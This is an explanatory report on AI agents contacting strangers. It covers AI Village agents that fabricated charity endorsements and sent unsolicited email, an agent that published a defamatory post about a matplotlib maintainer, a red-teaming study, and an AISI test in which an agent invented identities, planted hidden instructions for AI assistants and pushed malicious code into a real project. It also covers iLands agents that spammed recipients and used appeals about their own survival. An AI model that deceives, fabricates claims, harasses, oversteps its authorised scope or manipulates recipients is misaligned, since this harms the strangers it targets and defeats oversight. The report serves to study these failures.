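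In June 2025, the agency that regulates air pollution around Los Angeles narrowly rejected rules to phase out gas heaters, after receiving more than 20,000 comments against them. The Los Angeles Times later reported that the comments came through CiviClick, a company that sells AI-assisted campaigning. When the agency's staff contacted a small sample of the people named as senders, at least three said they had not sent comments. If they were right, the campaign used their names without permission and misled the agency about how many residents objected. The comments may not have decided the vote, because the gas industry and many local officials also opposed the rules.

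An agency can check for misused names without contacting everyone. If 5% of 20,000 comments are false, a random sample of 60 people has about a 95% chance of including at least one whose name was misused. The check works only if the people in the sample reply and the campaign has not supplied its own contact details in place of theirs.

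## November 2025 to spring 2026: agents with open-ended goals start sending email

The publicists and scammers in the previous section wanted their messages sent, but from the autumn of 2025 agents also began emailing strangers while pursuing goals that did not mention email. The best records come from the AI Village, because the non-profit Sage publishes almost everything its agents do there.

### Inside the village

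Sage opened the village in April 2025 with four agents. By the end of the year, 19 models from five companies had taken part, with about ten running at a time. Each agent has its own computer, full internet access and a Google account with Gmail, and all the agents share a chat room. The staff set a new goal every one to four weeks and then mostly let the agents work on their own. Anyone can replay the sessions and read the agents' chat, reasoning and memory files.

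The village runs only one copy of each model, with one accumulated memory. Tekofsky points out in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that the village's records show that an agent can behave in a certain way, but that another copy of the same model might have behaved differently.

### Three hundred emails

In October 2025 the agents' goal was to reduce global poverty as much as possible. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web page that tells people which benefits they may qualify for, and the Claude agents set out to promote it by emailing charities. In November their goal was to create a popular daily puzzle game. The agents copied the New York Times game Connections and wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts. In *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, Tekofsky counts about 300 emails that four Claude models tried to send over two weeks.

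Only a few dozen of the 300 emails reached anyone, because the agents had made up most of the addresses. Most of the emails also contained false statements. The worst of these followed a reply from Heifer International, the only charity that answered. Two of its staff separately wrote back to turn the tool down, and the agents then misrepresented Heifer's view of it to other charities.

| Agent | What it wrote about Heifer |
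|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Heifer found the tool "valuable", and a senior director had tested it |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Heifer had fully adopted it, and one or two more charities were joining |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Heifer had pointed out its potential for addiction recovery programmes |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | Heifer had validated it and was deploying it around the world |

The emails about the game also contained invented claims. Opus 4.1 wrote that many teachers were already using it to start the school day, Haiku 4.5 said that large healthcare organisations were using it, and Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials and user numbers.

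The public logs show how the refusal became an endorsement. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that a polite refusal proved that Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" their work, and they repeated the claim of validation. Memory may have made this worse, because Village agents condense their notes whenever the file gets too long, and Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* explains that the doubts behind a conclusion can disappear in the process. But Opus 4.1 still told charities about the supposed validation when its memory file also listed the refusal.

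Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' reasoning that they meant to lie. When Sonnet 3.7 made up its user numbers, it noted only that such figures would show the game's relevance. Sage later reviewed 109,000 summaries of its agents' reasoning and found 64 cases, about one in 1,700, in which an agent planned to fabricate something and then did so. False claims misled the charities that received them whether or not the agents intended to deceive, but intent matters for working out how to prevent such claims.

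Other models sent too few emails for a fair comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote seven, all truthful, and GPT-5 wrote seven that included made-up endorsements. In the game campaign, most of the Claude agents stayed accurate for their first five to ten emails, so Gemini may have stopped too early for inaccuracies to appear.

### The email to Rob Pike

The Christmas goal from the first section was to do as many, "and as wonderful", acts of kindness as possible for a variety of people. The opening message also urged the ten agents to pursue many different directions at once. On the first day, 22 December, Haiku 4.5 sent 24 thank-you emails and Claude Opus 4.5 sent 11. The next day they sent 31 and 12, and Sonnet 4.5 sent 14 more to craft bloggers.

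The agents agreed on a strict procedure for verifying this work, which they called Law M. An email counted once Gmail displayed its "Message sent" notice and the email appeared in the Sent folder. Law M did not require the recipient to respond, although the operator had said that an act would count only if the person confirmed that they appreciated it.

On Christmas Day, Opus 4.5 chose its recipients by their fame as programmers. Before emailing Pike, it had thanked Anders Hejlsberg, who designed the languages C# and TypeScript, and Guido van Rossum. In its log, which Willison extracted from the village's website, it called Pike "a legendary figure". As the first section described, the agent found Pike's address in a public code record and sent him the email. This took up four log entries because the agent repeatedly ended its session before it had finished. At 18:42 UTC it had typed the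 whole email but had not clicked "Send". A minute later it had sent the email and declared "Act #3" complete.

In one way this was an improvement on November, because the address was real and the email praised things Pike had actually done. But when agents are more accurate, more of their mail arrives. If the earlier agents had looked up addresses as carefully, charities and journalists would have received most of the 300 emails instead of a few dozen.

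Pike wrote on Bluesky, a social network, that he couldn't remember when he had last been so angry. The email carried a notice that its sender was an AI, so Pike was not deceived. He objected to being thanked by a machine for a career spent on simpler software, and to the money and natural resources that go into AI.

Dan Abramov, a programmer known for his work on the web library React, also complained. He told Opus 4.5 to explain to the whole village that spamming people is not a kindness, and to confirm that it had done so. The village's AI-written history dates both his complaint and van Rossum's to 18:10 on Christmas Day. That time cannot be right for van Rossum's, because the thank-you email to him went out at 18:28. When the agents discussed the two complaints, they also mentioned a rule that the staff introduced on the 26th, so Opus 4.5 had probably not read either complaint when it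 wrote to Pike.

### A human decision

Tekofsky's account of the 300 emails, which Sage had published in November, focused on the false claims. Willison thought this missed the point, because agents will obviously make mistakes. He objected to agents sending anything to strangers unless a person had decided to send it. He also disliked the signature "Claude Opus 4.5", because it had led some people to blame Anthropic, which had no part in running the village.

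Adam Binksmith, who co-created the village, replied that its agents had sent little email until recently, so the staff had not yet worked out a policy. The staff gave the agents email accounts to test how well AI can do real tasks that require contact with people, such as running a shop or organising an event. He conceded that they should have acted when the agents began emailing charities, but thought the emails had probably wasted very little time.

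Binksmith was probably right about the time involved, since reading 157 emails at thirty seconds each takes less than an hour and twenty minutes. But neither Pike nor Abramov complained about the time. The first section's estimate of the reading burden therefore leaves out part of the harm, the part Willison objects to. His rule would also have slowed the agents down. A person who spent one minute approving each email would have needed more than two and a half hours for all 157, and might have started to question whether anyone wanted to receive them.

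### Whether the new instruction held

On 26 December the staff told the agents not to email anyone who had not contacted them first. Willison at first considered this a weak remedy compared with shutting off the agents' email accounts. He then realised that an agent with a web browser could sign up for a free account elsewhere, so the village would need an instruction even if the staff shut off the existing accounts.

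The agents stopped emailing and began preparing unrequested contributions to open-source software. Half an hour later the staff banned those too. The agents spent the rest of the day writing guidance on waiting for consent before doing something kind, and building a web form through which people could ask for help. They asked for permission to launch the form but had received no answer by the end of the day.

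The ban on email appears to have lasted. In April 2026, on the village's first anniversary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised money for Doctors Without Borders through a public forum post. AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.5*, a running history of the agent that wrote to Pike, mentions no further email campaign up to December 2026. The evidence is thin because an AI writes these histories and they contain errors. According to AI Digest's summary of the poverty goal, for example, no charities replied, but Heifer sent two replies.

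The same history suggests that unsolicited contact continued after the email ban. When the goal was to gain subscribers on Substack, a newsletter platform, Opus 4.5's total stayed near 1,900 for months until a campaign of several thousand "likes" took it past 2,000. If these were likes on other people's posts, many of those people will have received unsolicited notifications. The instruction was about email, so an agent can obey it and still contact strangers in other ways.

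### How a harmless goal produces spam

An agent can verify within a minute that it has sent an email, but finding out whether the recipient liked it may take days, and usually no answer comes. An agent that has to report progress in a working day of about four hours will therefore tend to report what it has sent. This happened in the village, where the tally stood at 157 acts of kindness when one person had confirmed appreciating one.

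But a correct tally would not have solved the problem. Suppose an agent sends *n* emails, a share *a* of recipients confirm that they are pleased, and a share *b* are annoyed. By the operator's own rule the agent scores

*n* × *a*

which goes up with every email as long as *a* is above zero. Annoyed recipients don't reduce it. If one annoyed person cancels out *k* pleased ones, a score that took recipients into account would be

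*n* × (*a* − *k* × *b*)

and this falls with every email once *k* × *b* is greater than *a*. The known reactions by Christmas were one warm reply and three complaints, from Abramov, van Rossum and Pike. With *k* = 1, that makes a total of −2, compared with +1 under the operator's rule and +157 under the agents'. Most recipients said nothing and famous programmers complain in public, so −2 is no estimate of the campaign's real effect. It does show that agents who obeyed the counting rule perfectly would still have had a reason to keep sending.

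The agents could reason about consent. Within an hour of the ban, they were writing that a kindness people cannot decline puts pressure on them. They had not applied that idea while the goal rewarded something else. The wording of the goal also contributed, since "as many as you can" encourages quantity. The village ran each goal only once, so its records can't separate the effect of the wording from the effect of the models.

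Agents' clumsiness with email interfaces had also limited how many messages they sent. Opus 4.5 needed six minutes to send one email by clicking through the interface, a step that agents with a direct software connection can skip. The blogger behind AI Weirdness once received six emails from an agent within a minute.

### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

The village's agents stopped when a person told them to, but in February 2026 another agent tried to overturn a refusal. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain matplotlib, a charting program with about 130 million downloads a month, describes the incident in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), a series of posts on his blog, The Shamblog.

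An agent calling itself MJ Rathbun offered matplotlib a small change to make it run faster. The project accepts new code only if a person takes responsibility for it and can show that they understand it. Shambaugh had also reserved this task for beginners, and had spent longer describing it than it would have taken him to do it. He closed the request. The agent looked into his past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. It published a post that accused him of prejudice, hypocrisy and fear of competition, and presented some invented details as fact. It then replied to the closed request with a link to the post (Willison, 2026).

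The post persuaded some readers. Shambaugh estimates that about a quarter of the comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in places that linked to its post rather than to his account or the original discussion. The news site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations Shambaugh had never written or said. It withdrew the article and later admitted that AI had fabricated the quotations.

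The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. According to the account The Shamblog quotes, the operator had set the agent up as a "social experiment" to find and fix bugs in scientific software. The operator denied ordering the attack or seeing it before it went online, but had told the agent to blog often and usually answered its reports of other people's comments with "you respond, dont ask me". The operator also switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did, and left the agent running for six days after the post appeared.

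Nobody can verify the operator's account, and a person may have suggested the attack. Whether someone did matters a good deal for preventing a repeat, though Shambaugh argues that it makes little difference, because one person with a hundred such agents could harass thousands of people without being traced. If a person ordered the attack, it was harassment with a new tool, and the remedy is to find that person. But if the operator's account is true, the harmless goal of fixing bugs, a blog and a standing instruction not to ask were enough to produce the attack, and a filter for malicious instructions would have found none.

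The agent's goal gave it a reason to get its code accepted, but not to respect the policy that kept the code out. Its complaint was also pointless, because the maintainers later decided that the speed gain was too fragile to be worth having and would have rejected the change whoever had written it.

### What went wrong in a laboratory

In the same month, 20 researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents misbehave (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, *Agents of Chaos*, 2026). The agents ran on OpenClaw, the same free software MJ Rathbun used, which connects a language model to email, chat, stored notes and scheduled tasks. Four agents used the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers were looking for failures and ignored OpenClaw's advice against letting outsiders talk to an agent directly, so the study shows which failures can happen but not how often they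 do.

One failure involved no attacker. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it answered the same emails repeatedly because the instruction had no stopping condition. Over several days of adjustments, the owner first had the agent devise its own way to track its replies and finally restricted it to unread mail.

Another exchange lasted at least nine days. A researcher who owned neither agent told two of them to respond to each other's messages and add a follow-up question each time. During the exchange, they designed an agent coordination system that nobody had requested. The conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which probably cost less than a dollar, so their owner would not have noticed it from the bill. Only the two agents exchanged messages in this case, but agents run by two different operators could fall into the same loop by email, with people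 copied in.

The most serious message was an accusation that an agent called Ash emailed to all its contacts. A researcher had posed as Ash's owner by copying his display name in a new private chat. She told Ash that a fictitious man was planning violence, and asked it to warn as many people as possible. Ash's emails would have defamed the man if he had been real. Within minutes, several recipients were asking the researchers about the accusation. Ash also tried to post it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and failed only because its account was suspended.

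Ash's honest messages also caused trouble. It published a report on its first week of emailing people and named six researchers in it without asking them. When one of them objected, Ash apologised. It later announced more than a dozen times that it had finished responding, but it still answered whenever somebody new addressed it.

*Agents of Chaos* attributes such failures partly to the lack of a "stakeholder model", a stable picture of whom the agent serves, whom its actions affect and what it owes each of them. Without one, the agents tended to satisfy whoever was speaking most urgently or most recently. This explanation also fits the emails from the village. When an agent first emails a stranger, it has requests only from its operator and other agents, and it hears from the recipient only after sending the message, if at all.

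Unlike the village's agents, the laboratory agents seldom started anything themselves and kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. So not every agent with a mailbox will start sending mass email. The village's staff had given their agents a target to maximise and left them to pursue it, and MJ Rathbun's operator had told it to stop asking.

The agents also turned down several dishonest requests. One refused to forge the sender's address on an email, even after a researcher insisted that it was a harmless exercise. Another would not broadcast a fake system alert designed to make other agents leak information and spread a false rumour. These refusals depended on recognising a trick, so they did not extend to messages that involved no trick, such as a thank-you note to a stranger. The agent that wrote to Schneier in 2026 could email strangers while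 obeying all its rules on honesty. So could the agents on the iLands platform. Koebler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide* that by September they were doing useless work and then begging strangers for money.

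## July 2026: an agent invents people to deceive a software maintainer

Five months after the attack on Scott Shambaugh, one of AISI's agents posed as several people to get malicious code into a stranger's software. Nobody can check whether a person suggested the earlier attack, but that doubt does not arise here because AISI has transcripts of its agents' actions and the reasoning they wrote down as they worked.

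### Ten runs out of 122

AISI was comparing two simulated computer networks that it uses to test how well AI models can hack. Each agent had to break into a network and retrieve a protected piece of data. The agents had open internet access so they could download tools, and AISI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous hacking. It ran the exercise 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, between 25 and 28 July 2026, agents took 19 actions that targeted real people and organisations outside the exercise. Nine of those runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

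| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The clean record of each of the other five models is weaker evidence of a difference. If they shared the 44 runs evenly, each had about nine, and a model that misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 would have about a one-in-eight chance of nine clean runs. Most of the 19 actions were part of a single campaign by one agent, not separate incidents.

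### The campaign against one project

Mythos 5 first tried the methods that the exercise allowed. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that when these failed, the agent concluded that the simulated network downloaded software from GitHub, a site where programmers publish their code. It searched GitHub for words related to the exercise and mistook a matching project for part of it. The project belonged to a real programmer with no connection to AISI.

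Willison (2026) describes the main diagram in AISI's technical report, which shows a 34.5-hour timeline. The agent opened a GitHub account and submitted a change that contained malicious code, describing it as a fix for a crash. It emailed both project maintainers under invented names, sent five files, and planted hidden instructions for any AI coding assistant that might read the project's pages. It also left a fake automated notice for the next AI agent that the change had already been approved.

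Sinan Can Demir, a student at the University of Texas at Dallas, warned the maintainer that the change contained malware, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The agent denied this, then posed as another programmer on a second account and wrote that it had reviewed the code and seen no malware. It used the first account to thank the second for the "independent verification". A summary of the agent's reasoning shows that it planned to post the second comment a few minutes after the first so that it "reads as independent feedback rather than coordinated".

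When a reviewer pointed out problems, the agent called them an honest mistake and pretended to correct them while trying to add the malicious code again. It also edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. XenoSpectrum reports that the run ended only when the agent reached its token limit.

Unlike the AI Village agents, who showed no sign of meaning to mislead anyone with their false claims about Heifer, this agent delayed its second comment specifically to mislead whoever read it. Socket's *UK Cyber Test* quotes AISI's technical report as calling this the first time AISI had seen unprompted deception of such severity against a real person.

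Some false identities outlasted the runs that created them. One agent left public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts. Later agents found and used those accounts. Risky Bulletin's *Meta's AI joins Anthropic and OpenAI in the hacky-hacky* suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was one of these later agents. It also reports that Mythos 5 sometimes held back from more extensive hacking.

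### Why the agent did it

AISI's main explanation is that the agent was persistent. It had a difficult task and looked for another method whenever one failed. The transcripts fit this explanation, since the agent turned to outsiders only after the permitted methods had failed. But persistence does not explain why the agent treated deceiving a stranger as acceptable.

The exercise was partly at fault. Some prompts mistakenly barred agents from the part of the network they needed to solve the task. Mythos 5 received such a prompt in ten runs and tried to attack the forbidden part in seven of them, according to XenoSpectrum. AISI thinks models are more likely to break rules when a task is nearly impossible. But in some runs, an agent took unsanctioned actions even though it had everything it needed to solve the task as intended.

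AISI had also not told the agents what they must not do on the internet. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, lists this among the possible causes in the technical report. No instruction ruled out social engineering, which means manipulating people to get into a system. AISI says it had not previously been clear that models with alignment training needed such an instruction.

Finally, the agent may have believed the maintainer was fictional, since its reasoning referred to the people it was attacking as "personas". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes how AISI tested this explanation by replaying the incident. During a long task, an agent's software periodically replaces the record of its work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the agent submitted the malicious code and removed wording that misleadingly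 described real people as simulated. They then added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise and that the agent was on the real internet.

The researchers let Mythos 5 continue from each version of the summary for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the internet's responses so that nothing reached a real person. Separately, they asked the model whether continuing would harm anyone real. Once the summary had about four additions, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it continued in 3 of 25.

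If the agent had attacked only because it thought the maintainer was fictional, evidence that he was real should have stopped it. The explicit prohibition had a much larger effect than the 16 facts, so the lack of one probably mattered in the original incident. A prohibition might work better in the operator's own instructions than in a summary. But with so few replays, the prohibition's true failure rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%, and even 3% is high for a rule meant to protect strangers.

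The model's answers to direct questions may also differ from what it considers while working. When Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident with several models, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs, depending on the model, contained any reasoning about harm to real people.

When asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave bad reasons for thinking he was not. The most common was that the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers use such assistants. It also argued that the exercise had to be solvable and other routes looked blocked, so the maintainer must be part of the exercise. Another reason was that the project fitted the exercise's theme, but the agent had found the project by searching for that theme. The researchers identified 15 kinds of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that he was not real, which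 let the attack continue.

They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that help complete tasks, though they had no access to the training data that could confirm it. The evidence best supports the explanation that the agent was persistent and had no effective rule against deceiving outsiders, and that the faulty prompts made matters worse. The agent's claim that the maintainer was fictional seems to have been more a justification than a cause.

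Such justifications can also mislead software that monitors an agent by reading its reasoning. In a separate incident, Anthropic found that its monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's behaviour because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable.

### Other models and ordinary use

Järviniemi and colleagues also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to test whether other models would do the same. Each scenario began with a summary of failed attempts and had a clearly stated target. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise.

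| Model | Simulated runs | Tried to deliver malicious code |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Opus 4.8 created a fake identity in 27% of its runs, more than three times as often as it tried to deliver malicious code. Both rates might have been higher, because in 153 of its 200 runs the exercise was unfinished when the model reached the limit on how much text it could handle.

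The zeros have different explanations. When GPT-5.5 held back, it usually cited a practical obstacle, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope, but it also often suspected that the exercise was testing its behaviour. Mythos 5 considered that possibility in only 2% of runs. XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic suggests better training may have helped its newer models, but that AISI cannot rule out that they behaved well because they recognised the test.

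By contrast, GPT-6 Astra described the results it was getting as fabricated in 89% of its runs, so it may have attacked because it had recognized that nobody would be hurt. AISI still treats the attacks as a warning, because in the real incident a model wrongly described its targets as simulated.

None of this shows how often agents deceive strangers in ordinary use. The agents' task was to break into a network, and human hackers often do that by manipulating people. An agent told to sell software or raise money has less reason to pose as several people. AISI reports no clear sign of similar activity outside tests and says the configurations it tested are not commercially available.

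iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only by invitation, for defensive security work, and without the safety filters built into Fable 5, a related model available to the public. The lack of filters matters less than it might seem to, because filters against hacking might miss a comment that only vouches for someone else's code, as content filters missed the romance-scam conversations.

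### What stopped the agent

Demir's warning and the maintainer's refusal kept the malicious code out of the project. A suspicious member of the public also ran the code, but in an isolated environment. The agent briefly gained access to that environment, according to Willison's description of the diagram. WorkOS, a software company, says that GitHub does not run automated checks on a first-time contributor's code until someone approves them, and that nobody approved them in this case.

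The people who stopped the attack could inspect the code and see what it did, regardless of how many invented people supported it. A journalist who receives a pitch, or an author who hears from a supposed literary agent, often has little to judge except the sender. AISI acknowledges that several cases were close calls that depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

AISI detected the activity on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Within an hour, staff had stopped every run and isolated the machines, but unsanctioned activity had been going on since 25 July. AISI was not monitoring the agents' behaviour as the exercise ran. If an agent had only sent emails through an ordinary web page, as the one that wrote to Rob Pike did, its traffic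 might not have looked unusual.

### Changes and reviews

AISI worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left behind and notify the users the agents had contacted. AISI said it would restrict network access during hacking tests, monitor the tests in real time, and check beforehand that the intended solution works. By October, open internet access was no longer standard in these tests, according to Anthropic.

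AISI also began searching older tests for similar behaviour. By August, it had scanned about 40,000 transcripts containing nearly four million messages, iTnews reports. AISI does not appear to have published any results by December 2026.

OpenAI confirmed AISI's findings (Constellation Research, *UK's AISI finds 19 instances where Anthropic's Mythos, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried*). Anthropic at first called for "a broader conversation" about how to test capable agents safely (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). In October, after its own investigation, Anthropic judged the model's behaviour severe (Arghire, *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack*, 2026).

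AISI also arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to review the incident. Järviniemi and colleagues write that AISI is sharing the transcripts with METR, but as of December 2026 no review appears to have come out. METR's separate agreement with Anthropic covers other incidents, in which Claude models reached the internet because of a configuration mistake.

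## September 2026: thousands of agents on one platform, and why sending limits fell short

In September 2026, journalists and academics began complaining about agents that mostly told the truth about what they were, unlike the agent in AISI's test, which invented people to deceive one maintainer. Many of these agents ran on iLands, a platform that the start-up PawLogic opened to the public in late July. People create agents there through a phone app and then largely leave them to decide what to do. Each agent keeps its memories from one day to the next and can have its own email address.

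### A balance that runs down

An iLands agent also has a balance of tokens, which it uses up when it thinks, writes or uses a tool. An iLands token is a unit of account worth about a tenth of a cent of computing. An agent that runs out goes dormant but keeps its history and possessions. PawLogic's *iLands launches* (2026) calls this scarcity "a natural constraint rather than a forced script".

By early September, iLands had more than 27,000 agents, according to a post by PawLogic's founder, Kaixin Tang, that Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026) reproduces. Tang wrote that new agents started with 3,000 to 10,000 tokens and that the average agent used about 230 a day. At that rate, the smallest starting balance lasts 13 days and the largest about 43.

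Together, the agents were using about 6.2 million tokens a day, or $6,200 of computing. They could hire one another, but that only moved tokens between their balances, so new tokens had to come from PawLogic, the agents' owners or strangers. Tang said PawLogic was covering much of the cost.

Suppose an email costs an agent 50 tokens, equal to the five cents in the first section's example. If all the money from a $20 sale becomes tokens, it pays for 400 emails or keeps an average agent running for 87 days. The agent loses nothing by annoying the 399 people who don't buy, just as the AI Village agents lost nothing under their counting rule. An agent that wants to stay active therefore has a reason to ask strangers for money, even if nobody tells it to.

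Few strangers seem to have paid the agents. An iLands agent called Yun, quoted in *AI Has Learned to Panhandle* (Tangermann, 2026), had received no orders in 26 days. *The $200/Month CEO*, an agent's account of its own sales campaign, reports more than 5,000 emails, about ten replies from people and no revenue from any of them. A business that paid for its own emails would probably give up after results like these, but an iLands agent can continue for as long as PawLogic or the agent's owner tops up the balance.

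### What recipients got

Jay received two emails from agents that day, one from Organ's agent and the other from Razzlo, an iLands agent that had read the same discussion thread and offered a $20 report on DB Pro's competitors within 48 hours. Ernie Smith, who writes Tedium, heard from an agent called Leo Ashford, which had noticed that the site's error page repeated a myth about the origin of the "404" error and offered to do similar checks for a fee. Codega (2026), in *An “AI Agent” is begging us to buy their D&D module*, describes an email from an agent called Valdris seeking to advertise a five-page game adventure on the games site Rascal.

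Koebler lists some of the odder offers 404 Media received. One agent offered to fact-check an article for $20. Others had found small errors in out-of-print maps, or offered to watch unsecured surveillance cameras and describe what happened. One asked for payment to explain what an AI agent is. Another, which emailed strangers to ask for work, complained that a stranger had emailed it to demand unpaid work.

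| Recipient | Emails from iLands agents | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Futurism | More than a dozen | Six weeks |
| Ernie Smith | More than a dozen | Three days |
| Jeff Sebo | About 40 | One week |
| 404 Media | Three | A few hours |

Sebo, who works on the ethics of AI at New York University, sometimes got two of these messages within half an hour. Nearly all of them opened by mentioning his research on AI consciousness and welfare. Most then asked for a donation or offered to work for pay.

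An iLands agent, favour_ilands, questions Smith's count in *I checked the "AI agents are spamming inboxes" story at the source*, pointing out that the article also mentions "half a dozen" emails in two days. Both numbers can be right, because Smith had counted six by 10 September and several more arrived within three hours the next morning. A bigger problem with these counts is that all these people wrote about the emails because they had received so many. As Kgomo notes, only delivery records could show how many emails the agents sent in total.

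### The harm left after disclosure

Most of the emails stated that an AI was writing. This avoided one kind of deception and made the emails easier to block. All the emails Smith received came from the same domain, so a single filter rule would have caught them. But Smith had not asked for any of them. Jay compares such emails to a recorded sales call, which is no more welcome when the caller discloses that it is a recording.

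Sebo's 40 emails would take 20 minutes to read at thirty seconds each, but a good pitch takes longer. On 8 September, an iLands agent called Christopher wrote to Kgomo about his publishing tool, Caveat. It argued that Caveat's real competitor was a product called Ghost, and offered to write a short report on this. Kgomo says he can dismiss a generic pitch after half a sentence, but Christopher made a plausible argument about his work, and he had to think about it. If 40 such emails took three minutes each, they would take two hours a week. Better research can therefore make each email more relevant and still increase the total time recipients spend on them.

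Some agents also pressure recipients. Yun told Futurism that its falling balance made looking for work "a survival mechanic for me", and its profile picture appeared to show a child. Disclosing that the sender is an AI does not weaken this appeal, which works only if the recipient believes an AI might be shut down. Yun described its budget accurately, but "survival" implies that a shutdown would be permanent, and agents can recover from dormancy. Tang counted only 173 dormant agents, fewer than one in 150 on the platform. Kgomo adds that a recipient cannot tell from a claim of distress in an email whether it reflects the AI's condition or its instructions.

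The emails can also crowd out mail from people. The agents were trying to sell the same kind of research that Smith, a freelance writer, does for a living. Suppose Sebo also gets five emails a week from students he has never met. Alongside 40 from agents, those would be one in nine of his emails from strangers, and he might stop reading any of them. A student who needs advice from a particular professor can't just write to somebody else, as an agent can. Jay also worries that people may say less on public forums if every detail they mention brings a sales pitch.

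Jay proposes that agents sending email should name the public source that led them to the recipient, write only once unless the recipient replies, and contact only people their owners would have contacted personally. The last rule would cut the volume most, because owners have time to write to only a few people. But only the owner can tell whether an agent has followed it.

### PawLogic's response

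Tang apologised to Sebo on X and wrote that PawLogic's review had "found no platform directive or human orchestration behind these emails". That may well be true, but PawLogic had designed the token balance, which gave thousands of agents the same reason to write to strangers.

By 14 September, iLands emails had an unsubscribe link. Koebler confirmed that it let recipients opt out of all email from iLands. Tang said that PawLogic was still reviewing sending limits, checks for duplicate messages from different agents, and ways to stop contact.

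PawLogic does not appear to have published the outcome of that review by December 2026. On 23 October, iLands listed 77,508 active agents on its website, nearly three times Tang's earlier figure. The website also promoted agents that had succeeded by emailing strangers, which gave any agent that read it a good reason to try the same. Pip had written to the Cambridge philosopher Henry Shevlin and received a paid commission. Zack Addy had written to another philosopher, Toby Ord, and became the first iLands agent with confirmed earnings in dollars.

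The same page features a songwriting agent that chose "an open door over cold outreach", meaning it set up a public shop and waited for customers. favour_ilands was doing something similar in October, publishing articles and inviting readers to send it claims to check. Agents can look for work this way without taking up the time of people who aren't interested, but there is no public count of how many have switched to it.

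### Why a limit on each agent is not enough

A sending limit caps the number of messages that one agent may send. Suppose *N* agents may each send *m* messages a week, and they all choose from the same *R* attractive recipients. If every agent uses its full allowance, each recipient gets on average

*N* × *m* / *R*

messages a week. With 27,000 agents, one message a week each and 1,000 recipients, that comes to 27. With October's 77,500 agents, it comes to about 78, although no agent has broken the rule. To bring the average down to one, iLands would have to limit each agent to one email every 78 weeks.

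Real limits are far looser. Nylas, a company that sells email access for software, uses a cap of 200 emails a day per account in an example for its customers. *The $200/Month CEO* recommends ten new contacts a day, a rule its author adopted after annoying at least four people. If 27,000 agents each sent ten emails a day, spread evenly across the same 1,000 people, each person would get 1,890 a week. An average iLands agent could not afford ten emails a day, since 230 tokens a day pay for only four or five at the assumed price. The token balance may therefore restrict sending more than a cap like Nylas's would.

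Agents tend to choose the same small group of recipients. Many run on the same few models, which were trained on much the same text. Schneier suspects that this text makes him seem an obvious person to contact about security problems. Publicity also attracts more messages. According to Fast Company, after Shevlin posted about the agent that emailed him in February, more agents saw the post and wrote to him.

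The average also hides the worst cases. Sebo would have received his 40 emails if one in every 675 iLands agents had written to him once. A limit of one email a week per agent would have let all of them through. If every agent had sent its weekly email, the whole platform would have sent under 4,000 a day, too few to make iLands a bulk sender under Google's rules.

One person can also run many agents. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook* reports that the 1.5 million agent accounts on Moltbook, a social network for agents, seemed to belong to 17,000 people, or about 88 each. If each agent were limited to one message a week, the average owner could still send 88 a week. A platform could apply the limit to owners instead, if it can tell which accounts belong to the same person. But that would not help a recipient who gets messages from thousands of owners with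 one agent each.

### Counting by recipient

A recipient limit caps how many messages one person can receive from all the agents on a platform combined. If the cap is one a week, each of the 1,000 popular recipients gets only one email, however many agents join. The platform holds back the other 26,000 emails, or the agents send them to less prominent people. If the agents find 26,000 new recipients, nobody gets more than one email, but the total reading time is still about 225 hours a week.

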